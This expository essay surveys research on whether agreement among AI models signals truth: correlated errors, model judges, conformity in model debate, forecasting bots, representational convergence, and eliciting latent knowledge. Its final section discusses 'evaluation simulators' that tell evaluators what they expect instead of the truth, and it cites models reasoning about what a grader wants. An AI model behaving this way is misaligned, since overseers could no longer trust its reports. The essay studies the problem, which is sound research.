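The study tested small and medium-sized open models that gave one-word answers. Stronger models would score better on many of these questions, but the study's main lesson doesn't depend on the scores. None of the models could look anything up, so polling them about events after their training could not provide information that none of them had. All five scored between 45% and 54% on those questions by majority vote.

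### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

A natural remedy is to ask models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined how much variety this provides, using more than 350 models. Of these, 71 answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. For another 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

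In the group of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 5 percentage points more often if one of them was a standard deviation more accurate, but only 2 points more often if they had the same developer. Replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones from rival companies will reduce errors, but the new models may share more of the errors that remain. Accurate models may share errors partly because their internal representations are similar.

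These baselines overstate the problem somewhat. People who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting, so even independent students would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessers. The answer key can also be wrong, in which case two models that both answer correctly will appear to share a mistake. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) studied 37 models and found 160 questions that every model appeared to get wrong. All 37 gave the same answer to one of these questions, and 36 gave the same answer to each of six others. Some of this agreement was due to flaws in the test. Faulty questions make up a larger share of models' apparent errors as the models improve.

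Still, shared mistakes distort scores when one model marks another. Suppose a judge model gets 80 of 100 questions right and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. A weaker model gets 60 right, all of them among the judge's 80. Both models are wrong on the judge's other 20 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of those, the judge marks 12 errors as correct and reports a score of 72. A stronger model gets 90 right, including all of the judge's 80. It loses marks on the 10 questions that it gets right and the judge gets wrong. Both are wrong on the last 10, and if they again give the same answer on 60% of those, the stronger model gains 6 marks and its reported score is 86. The real gap between the two models is 30 points, but the reported gap is 14. Kim and colleagues found this pattern with real judges, which inflated the scores of models weaker than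 themselves, especially those from the same company, and marked down stronger ones.

Newer models seem to be more alike than older ones. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), Nakayashiki and Watanabe had 18 models from 11 companies rank the sentences of web documents by importance, and compared their choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. When each picked 14 sentences from a typical 70-sentence document, two readers shared about 4 choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, shared almost 9. Much of the overlap came from the sentences' positions in the document. After correcting for position, the typical pair of models still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did, and pairs from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024. The difference between models and readers shrank but did not disappear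 when the researchers applied the same sampling procedure to both sets of choices.

There is no correct sentence to highlight, so these models were not making shared errors. But the finding suggests that a panel with one model from each company may have fewer points of view than models.

### Agreement as a measure of confidence

Even if voting doesn't improve the answers, agreement might help a user judge how far to trust them. Perhaps an answer that a model gives 49 times out of 50 can be trusted more than one it gives 20 times. Software that automatically decides which answers to accept often relies on this assumption. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested it using 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each,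 and from AIME, a mathematics competition.

Answers with more agreement were more often right, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that agreement ranked the answers perfectly by correctness. It was lowest for the largest model on the science questions. On 77% of those questions, at least 80% of the model's answers agreed, and 48% of these high-agreement answers were wrong. The model's majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so strong agreement was almost no evidence that an answer was right. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step. Its high-agreement answers were wrong 28% of the time, compared with 42% overall.

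Some of the agreement was on the answer's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of them. Fifty matching letters may therefore reflect a tendency to pick the option in a particular position.

Ding then asked Claude models some of the same science questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 of them, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as their separate preferences would predict. The result for Sonnet 4.6 was similar. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both missed, which could be chance. The samples are small, and a few questions may have faulty answer keys, but the results show that a matching answer from a rival company's model is not independent confirmation.

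Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. A program that stopped once the answers had settled used 60% fewer samples without making more errors. This fits the weak correlations, because if the first few answers agree, the next 40 probably will too, whether or not they are right.

### What happens when models confer

In the experiments so far, the models answered separately. Developers also let models discuss a question, hoping that one will catch another's mistake. Discussion can correct errors, but it also makes the models less independent.

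*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, July 2026) examines what makes a model change its answer. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw how several others had voted but not their reasons, and answered again. In one case Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in someone's hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. After three peers gave the reverse answer, it switched to theirs.

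A safeguard that blocks harmful changes of answer and allows good ones would have to identify which original answers were right because, as Hu points out, a change away from an answer is harmful exactly when that answer was right. Across six families of models, the best signals of whether a model's first answer was right scored between 0.64 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Changing the models' activations along a direction associated with correctness didn't help either, because it raised or lowered the frequency of good and bad changes together.

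Whether a group of models reached the right consensus depended largely on whether most of them were right at the start. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, groups that began mostly right reached the right consensus 71–100% of the time, compared with 0–32% for groups that began mostly wrong. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 made no difference. Groups of different models were 60–66% accurate, while their best members were 71–77% accurate. When a minority was right, the others outvoted it at least 71% of the time.

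This is what we would expect from Condorcet's theorem if the models also tend to conform. But Hu's models saw votes and not arguments, so the experiment is a better test of peer pressure than of debate. A model that explained why heat flows from a warm hand to cold ice might have persuaded the others.

Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, had models exchange messages about a logic puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason and compared them with people. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the players must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most people pick the vowel but forget the odd number. Shao took 100 groups of people who had discussed the puzzle online and replaced each person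 with a DeepSeek model that began from that person's initial answer.

In the 45 groups where every person had spoken, the people reached full agreement 51% of the time. The models reached it 85% of the time in ordinary chat mode and 96% in a mode that reasons at length before answering. Much of this agreement was on the right answer. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers in the puzzle with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. In reasoning mode, the models still agreed in 99% of the 100 groups, but the proportion of groups that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12% to 74%. Anyone who judged the answers by the amount of agreement would have missed this change. The new wording was less natural, which may have made the puzzle harder.

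Shao also hid the models' messages from one another. In chat mode, full agreement fell from 87% to 31%, so most of it depended on seeing what the others had written. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100% to 91%, so the models usually reached the same answer without any contact, even though they started from different people's answers.

### A panel of judges that worked

Voting by models can also work well. *Composition, Not Conversation* (Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote of eleven open models to mark a huge number of answers to questions about pictures. To test the panel, two people independently marked 400 of the conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. The panel's verdict matched theirs 96.0% of the time (16 mismatches), compared with 92.5% for the best single model (30 mismatches).

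The strictest of the eleven judges accepted about 40% of answers and the most lenient 72%. All eleven agreed on only 28% of conversations. Every model was biased towards its own answers, by 2.6 percentage points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. A majority vote handles these differences well because strict and lenient judges err in opposite directions, and a model biased towards its own answers has only one vote in eleven.

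Agreement was informative here too. When the judges were unanimous, they matched the people 99.1% of the time, and when they were split, 94.8%.

The judges also had a *reference answer* that people had written and checked, so they only had to decide whether a reply meant the same thing, without working out what was in the picture. Six of the eleven got fewer than 60% of the picture questions right when they had to answer for themselves. If they had marked one another without the reference, they could have approved many mistakes they shared. The judgment about the picture came from a person who had looked at it, and if that person had miscounted the dogs, all eleven models would have marked replies against the wrong number.

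### How forecasting bots caught up with people

Forecasters do not get a reference answer, so their success is harder to explain this way. Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares AI systems with a team of ten professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the best bots by 20 points per question. In summer 2026, they led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 94% of the time. This is a statistical tie, but scores vary so much between questions that it doesn't prove the teams are equal.

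Other comparisons have had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds that AI probably forecasts as well as people with outstanding records. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines.

The summer comparison also shows that adding more bots does not by itself improve a combined forecast. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, a much wider gap than for the team of the top ten bots. Part of the difference may be luck, since some of the top ten will have just happened to do well. But weak forecasters can also make a combined forecast less accurate, and including more of them does not fix that. Four of the professionals individually beat every bot, so the tie between the professionals' team and the team of ten bots suggests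 that combining forecasts helped the bots at least as much as it helped the people.

The bots on Metaculus predicted events better than chance, but the models that Denisov-Blanch and colleagues polled did not. The bots use stronger models and also do things that a poll does not, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes systems that read the news, buy access to unusual data and assign models from different companies to different parts of a question. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the company Preseen, gives examples from a Preseen bot. For one question, the bot read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

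Developers can also test a bot on past events, as long as they keep it from seeing anything published afterwards. They change its instructions, run it again and keep the changes that improve its forecasts. Each outcome is an external check, and over time these checks determine which bots stay in use and which forecasts go into the average. Two bots that consult different documents are also less likely to make the same mistake than two copies of a model answering from memory.

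### How much is a unanimous verdict worth?

The successful groups used outside information, either a reference answer or fresh evidence and a record of past results. This is also why repeated sampling works well in programming and formal mathematics, where a test or a proof checker can reject bad answers. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93%. A reliable checker can then find a correct attempt, but a majority vote would almost certainly reject it if the wrong attempts agreed with one another.

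The operator has no such checker for bacteria, but she can use her laboratory records to see how often the systems are right when they agree. If the laboratory has confirmed 90 of 100 unanimous reports of contamination, that record gives her a better estimate of the next one's reliability than any formula could, provided that the tank, the sensors and the models stay much the same. Kim and colleagues similarly advise anyone who uses one model to mark another to measure the judge's errors against known answers for each model it marks.

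She will probably want to send samples to the laboratory when the models disagree, since at least one must be wrong. She should also send some when all five classify the water as clean. Otherwise the laboratory would never catch the mistakes they all share, and her records would make the panel look more reliable than it is.

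## Do models with similar internal representations share an accurate picture of the world?

When models give the same answer, they may be repeating a mistake they all learned. Researchers can also compare the models' internal representations, and some take similarity there as a sign that the models have learned what the world is like. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of the world, even when one learns from photographs and another from text. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. According to the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and capable models infer the reality behind them.

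Different models come to represent their inputs in similar ways. According to the argument, the best explanation is that they are all modelling the same world, so their representations must track that world. Huh and colleagues compare this to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth. If they are right, a high similarity score between models is evidence that their representations are accurate, and researchers can compute it without measuring anything outside the models.

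They support the explanation with a proof about a simplified world, in which a camera and a writer each turn every event into a distinct observation and lose nothing. Models learn which observations occur close together. For some common training methods, the similarity a model assigns to observations *a* and *b* ends up, apart from a constant, as

log( *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ).

If tanks appear 10% of the time and pipes 20%, they would appear together 2% of the time by chance. If they actually appear together 6% of the time, the ratio is 6% to 2%, or 3. Each event has exactly one picture and one description, so the ratio is the same in the pictures as in the descriptions, and the vision model and the language model learn the same similarities.

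Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real observations lose information. A photograph of a clean tank may be identical to one of a tank contaminated with bacteria, so two models could agree completely about tanks without either representing the bacteria. Even in the simplified world, the models learn only what occurs together, but an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with interventions.

### Counting shared neighbours

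Two networks' activations may differ in length and arrangement, so researchers can't compare them number by number. Instead, they compare which inputs produce similar activations in each network. Suppose we give four photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. We then find each photograph's nearest neighbour among the other photographs, and each caption's nearest neighbour among the other captions.

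| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | Grain silo | Lake | No |
| Grain silo | Water tank | Water tank | Yes |
| Lake | Fish | Fish | Yes |
| Fish | Lake | Lake | Yes |

The models share three neighbours out of four, a score of 0.75. Choosing neighbours at random would give 1/3 on average, because each item has three possible neighbours.

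Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours across models. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, where chance is about 0.01 and a perfect match is 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

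### Why large networks look alike by chance

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of inputs at once. A common one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), takes each model's table of similarities between every pair of inputs and scores how well the two tables match, from 0 to 1.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can get high similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. One cause is width, the number of values in each activation. Long lists of random numbers are nearly perpendicular to one another, so in a very wide network with random activations, every input resembles only itself. Two such networks match well although their activations contain no information about the inputs. For *n* inputs with *d* random values each, the expected CKA is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is 0.89 for 1,024 inputs and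 8,192 values. The effect is smaller in real networks because their activations are less random. Neighbour overlap largely avoids this problem, because its chance level depends only on the numbers of neighbours and inputs.

Similarity scores also rise with the number of layers in the models. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs to compare, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will be well above the average.

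Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions so that each picture gets a random one, then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and set a threshold *c* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then convert the original score *s* to (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or to zero if *s* is below *c*. An original score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

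Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models agreed on which inputs were near each other, but not on the distances between them. The researchers therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours.

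### Can the correction hide a real trend?

In *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026), Shi, Han and colleagues replied that the loss of global similarity may come from the way Gröger and colleagues correct the maximum score across layers. CKA's chance level differs between layers, and the threshold reflects the layers where that level is highest, which need not be the layers that produced the best real score. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the correction turns an increase with model size into a decrease.

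Shi and colleagues found such changes in three of four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best ones, the correction did not change the direction of the trend in any family. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, since LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, and the results depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Huh and colleagues limit extreme values first. Without that step, BLOOMZ's trend in the middle layers went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap, so even the result that survived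 the recalibration is less secure than it looks.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models' agreement about which inputs are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods. It compares each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and finds that more capable models share more links. But these trees always include the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the shared links, so most of this evidence shows only local agreement.

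### How detailed is the shared picture?

With only 1,024 pictures, a model may pick a poor neighbour because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In a large collection, a vision model may reasonably match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model may just as reasonably match its caption with one about the same make.

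Koepke and colleagues tested agreement about broad categories by letting the number of neighbours grow with the collection, and the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. Longer captions helped, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. The models apparently represent cars as more like lorries than like frogs, but differ in how they organise the cars.

This coarse agreement is still informative. DINOv2, the vision model in these tests, learned without captions, so it could not have picked up a false belief from text. If its neighbours match a language model's, the language model has probably learned something about how things look. The match may also go with broader knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on pictures with careful, detailed captions. Models that shared more neighbours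 with a vision model also scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (a correlation of 0.66). The correlation with mathematics scores was not significant. This compares whole models, though, and a model that knows more in general can still be wrong about a particular tank.

### Similar representations and wrong answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) compared how 14 language models represented 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and popular misconceptions. The average CKA, a measure of how similar the representations were, was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. If the similarity came from representing the world correctly, we might expect it to be greatest on the problems the models solved.

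These are raw scores, and with only about 200 problems in each group and thousands of values in each activation, much of the similarity could be due to chance. But neighbour overlap, which is less affected by this problem, showed the same pattern (0.645 against 0.584). The pattern was clear for science and misconceptions, negligible for common sense, and reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and have not tested it.

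A defender of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that a model may represent a question accurately and still fail to answer it correctly, and another of Usama and Chang's results fits this reply. They divided each model at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict from the activations whether the answer would be right. Average similarity between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models seem to represent the questions similarly and then process them differently. The hypothesis remains defensible as a claim about inputs, but similarity is a poor guide to whether an answer is true. Pairs of models that gave different answers even had more similar representations than pairs that gave the same answer.

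### What is a shared representation about?

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similarity between representations cannot determine what they are about. They use a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose an internal state occurs when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. If the state represents dogs, the system has mistaken the horse for a dog. But the state might instead represent "dog or badly lit horse", and then the system has made no error. Finding the same state in a second model doesn't help, because it could be interpreted in the same two ways. Landau and Keren think researchers must find out what the state does in the model and how it contributes to success or failure.

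*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the pattern in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. A single rotation roughly converts one model's patterns into another's. The researchers took a word's pattern from a text-only model, rotated it and added it to a vision-language model's internal representation of part of an image. This changed the vision-language model's report of what was in that part.

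This is better evidence than similarity alone, because it shows that the models use the shared structure in similar ways. It doesn't show that the structure makes their reports accurate, since the added pattern changed the report while the picture stayed the same. The two models are also not fully independent, because a vision-language model has learned from text too.

### Other causes of convergence

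Networks with similar architectures can have similar representations before any training. Usama and Chang found that untrained language models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, and that their neighbour overlap was also higher. Architecture is a weaker explanation for the match between vision and language models. Shuffling the captions changes neither network, so any overlap above the shuffled baseline must depend on something a picture has in common with its own caption.

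Similarities between models' internal representations may come as much from people as from the world. People choose what to photograph and how to categorize it, and models from different companies learn from much of the same internet. Usama and Chang cite 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues that identify overlap in datasets and tasks as a cause of similarity. Researchers could measure this effect by training networks of the same design on datasets that overlap to different degrees. If the similarity disappeared as the overlap did, shared data would be the better explanation. If it persisted between networks trained on, say, radar and touch, without any human descriptions, the case that it comes from the world would be much stronger.

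Training objectives also matter, and researchers can isolate their effect by keeping the data and architecture fixed. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) suggest how different objectives might produce the pattern that Gröger and colleagues found. They treat each representation as a sum of attributes, such as "metal", "large" and "holds water". Models that encode the same attributes will place similar neighbours around each object, but the distances between objects will differ if the models' objectives give the attributes different weights.

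Bangachev and colleagues also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones, as we would expect if more examples reduce random error. But if many texts repeat a misconception, models may represent it very consistently.

These causes don't rule out the influence of a common world, since the world may shape the models through the data they share. To find out whether the similarity comes from the world or only from the records, researchers need a case where the records are inaccurate. Suppose several waterworks each train a model on their own logs, and some use a type of sensor that overstates the chlorine level when the water is cloudy. Researchers then give all the models the same new logs, for which a laboratory has measured the true levels. If the models trained on faulty readings resemble one another but not the rest, their similarity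 comes from the shared fault. If they use other measurements to correct for the fault, and come to resemble both the accurately trained models and the laboratory's results, the world has shaped their representations despite the faulty readings.

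## Can human judgement verify what humans cannot observe?

When nobody has measured the answer to a question, developers usually rely on people to judge what a model tells them, but the model may have worked out something those people cannot see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train a model to report such facts. This is difficult because a model trained on people's judgements can do equally well by telling them what it knows or by telling them what they would have believed anyway.

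### The diamond and the camera

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. In one of them, a thief puts a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera and takes the real diamond away. The predicted video looks fine, but the predictor could hardly have predicted it correctly without representing the screen. Its activations therefore contain information that would change people's minds about those actions.

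Developers could try to get at that information by adding a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on easy cases, where any tampering is clumsy enough for people to notice, and hope that it also answers honestly in hard ones.

Training on easy cases could produce an *honest reporter* (Christiano and colleagues' "direct translator"), which translates what the predictor represents into terms people use. It could also produce an *evaluation simulator*, which works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude and gives that as its answer. Both get every easy case right. When the thief uses the screen, the honest reporter answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. The simulator can give this wrong answer without any motive to deceive, because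 people produced the training answers by watching videos and it has learned to do the same.

### Who can see the sunshine?

Friedl and colleagues make the problem precise with *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows show what affects what. Their main example is again the system that answers weather questions from one station's report, which gives temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine.

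| Part of the diagram | Kind | Arrows lead to it from |
|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | Chance variable | Nothing |
| The three measurements | Chance variables | Sunshine |
| The question | Chance variable | Nothing |
| The system's answer | Decision | The question and the measurements |
| The reward in training | Utility | The question, the measurements and the answer |

An arrow into a decision means the system has that information when it answers. Sunshine has no arrow to the answer, but it affects the measurements, so the system can make a good guess. There is also no arrow from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have only the same report and cannot check an answer about sunshine against the actual sunshine.

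The diagram also represents changes in the environment. If the reports start coming from a hotter country, for example, the average temperature might rise from 10°C to 20°C. Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* if it earns the highest possible expected reward after every such change.

They can then define truthfulness and honesty exactly. Suppose the system gives the answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y*.

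- The answer is truthful if *Y* = *y*.
- The answer is honest if *P*(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ *P*(*Y* = *y*′ | *o*) for every other possible value *y*′. Here *o* is what the system observes, and *P* is the probability according to the system's own model of the world.

If the system assigns a probability of 60% to sun and 20% each to rain and fog, the honest answer is "sun", just as it would be if sun were at 99%. A system can therefore be honest in this sense without reporting how unsure it is, which the waterworks operator would want to know before she opens a valve.

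Honest answers and truthful answers coincide under two conditions. What the system observes must leave only one possible value for the variable, and the system must be capable enough for its probabilities to be close to the real ones. Friedl and colleagues prove that the error in its probabilities shrinks at least in proportion to its regret, the amount by which it falls short of the best possible reward. Once the error is below one half, the true value has more than half of the system's probability, so the system's best guess is right. (The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem about causal models and inherits most of its assumptions.)

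The condition on observations is strict. A referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time does not meet it, and neither does the operator's system if harmless silt can produce the same readings as bacteria.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the condition fails. Suppose an infallible video review checks each of the referee's calls after the match, and he earns a bonus for every correct one. He earns the most by reporting his best guess each time, although some guesses will be wrong. The problem arises when the reviewer is fallible too.

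### What an engineer's approval rewards

Friedl and colleagues also consider a model that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct. Suppose an engineer correctly labels all 1,000 snippets used for training, and the model earns a point each time it matches her label. It can get full marks either by reporting whether the code is correct or by predicting what she will think.

The developers then give it 100 harder snippets with subtle faults, and the engineer misjudges 30 of them. If the honest model is right about all 100, the results look like this:

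| | Training snippets approved | Harder snippets approved | Harder snippets judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model | 1,000 of 1,000 | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Evaluation simulator | 1,000 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

By the engineer's own assessment, the worse model is perfect and the better one is wrong almost a third of the time.

One of Friedl and colleagues' two theorems covers this case. It shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and if the training method does not distinguish between agents that are robustly capable on the training cases. They prove this by comparing a reward for giving the most probable answer with a reward for matching the evaluator. Both rewards favour exactly the same behaviour in training, so training might produce an agent that pursues the evaluator's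 approval everywhere.

The other theorem concerns an evaluator who makes mistakes during training. The mistakes are *learnable* if the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. If the mistakes are learnable, every agent that is robustly capable by the training reward is an evaluation simulator.

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 training snippets fail when two users change the same record at once, and the engineer always passes code with this fault. An honest model scores 980 and a simulator scores 1,000, so training favours the simulator. Now suppose she instead mislabels 20 snippets because her finger slips at random. No model can predict which ones, so the best policy is still to report whether the code works, which scores 980 on average. The labels are 98% correct in both cases, but dishonest reports raise a model's score only when the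 mistakes follow a pattern.

Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising only answers that an evaluator is confident are wrong, and training an AI critic to point out where she might be mistaken. If the engineer declined to label the 20 snippets, both models would score 980 out of 980. This would remove the simulator's advantage, but the developers would again be unable to tell the models apart by their scores.

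*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that versions of several leading models saved during training reasoned explicitly about what the grader wanted, without special prompting. This doesn't show that the models are evaluation simulators, since a model can think about the grader and still answer honestly. But it is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

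### How much do the theorems rule out?

The theorem about flawless training depends heavily on the word "indifferent". Friedl and colleagues call a method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. The theorem shows that developers who cannot rule out a simulator on other grounds cannot rule it out by giving perfect feedback, but it doesn't show that a simulator is likely. This result follows almost directly from the assumption, but it is useful because it means that better marking of the same kind of question will never be enough by itself to rule out a simulator.

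The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour can produce an honest agent with certainty. That holds only if every such strategy is indifferent, which is not obvious. Neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, and an honest policy might be the simpler one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Burns and colleagues in which strong models trained on a weaker model's answers avoided some but not all of its errors. Harris and colleagues suggest that the errors that persist are systematic. Studies also differ on how well training on easy questions prepares a model for hard ones, as *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes.

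The theorem about learnable mistakes has a similar gap. It applies only to agents that earn the highest possible reward, so it doesn't cover an honest model that scores 980 out of 1,000. In practice, training often ends before a model reaches the highest reward, and it might end with an honest model.

The theorems also make the problem look easier than it is by assuming that people and the system divide the world into the same variables, so that a question about the diamond refers to something in the system's own model. Christiano and colleagues think the hardest part of the problem may be that the variables don't match. Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. In the example, people can see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid. They notice that groups of five sometimes travel diagonally,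 and they give such a group a name. A predictor that tracks every cell has no variable for that name. To answer honestly, a reporter has to find the arrangement of cells that the name corresponds to, while a simulator can work from the totals that people see.

The honest answer can also be unclear. Suppose people believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and ask a system that represents viruses whether there was miasma at a party. Christiano and colleagues would want it to answer yes if ten guests caught flu, because "miasma" then stands for whatever made them ill together, but no if somebody had poisoned the guests. They set such borderline cases aside and concentrate on questions like whether the diamond is in the room, where a wrong answer is clearly wrong.

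### Attempts to break the tie

Since both reporters give the same answers in training, developers might choose between them by how they work. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to do this and look for a counterexample to each. They want a method that works however the predictor represents the world, so they reject a method if there is even one conceivable case in which it fails.

A preference for simplicity can select an honest reporter over a simulator, because a simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while an honest reporter needs only a translation. This works if, for example, the model of people takes 10 million parameters and the translation takes 1 million. But the translation may grow with the predictor, while the model of people stays the same size. For a much larger predictor, the translation might take 50 million parameters, and the same preference would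 then select the simulator.

**Speed.** An honest reporter can look up what the predictor has already worked out, but a simulator must infer what a human would conclude. However, looking things up takes longer in a larger predictor, and the simulator's inference may be quick if the training questions are easy. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than the others, and think that well-chosen hard training questions might overcome it.

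**Reading early results.** The simulator needs the predicted video, which is the last thing the predictor computes. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that rely on late results, but this can still favour a reporter that predicts what humans will believe. Suppose a thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief controls the camera, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it is still uncertain. The reporter can therefore predict the owner's belief from earlier results than it would need to report whether the diamond is safe.

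People could check the reporter's consistency by comparing its answers about two nearly identical break-ins, where the tampering is visible in only one. A simulator would report tampering only in the visible case, which might look suspicious. But a more elaborate simulator could predict which set of answers people would find consistent and give that set.

Researchers now use consistency to train language models without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained models on their own answers, chosen to be consistent with each other. On three tasks, including checking solutions to school mathematics problems, this worked as well as training on correct labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, then tested similar methods on more difficult data. In some datasets, another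 feature stood out more than truth did. In others, the training examples were unbalanced or some questions had no definite answer. No method performed reliably on any of these three challenges. This is a practical version of the same counterexample, since a set of answers that records what people believe can be as consistent as one that records the truth.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published Christiano and colleagues' report, offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, including 32 main prizes for proposals that overcame every counterexample it had already listed. Its *ELK prize results* gives a new counterexample to each family of winning proposals.

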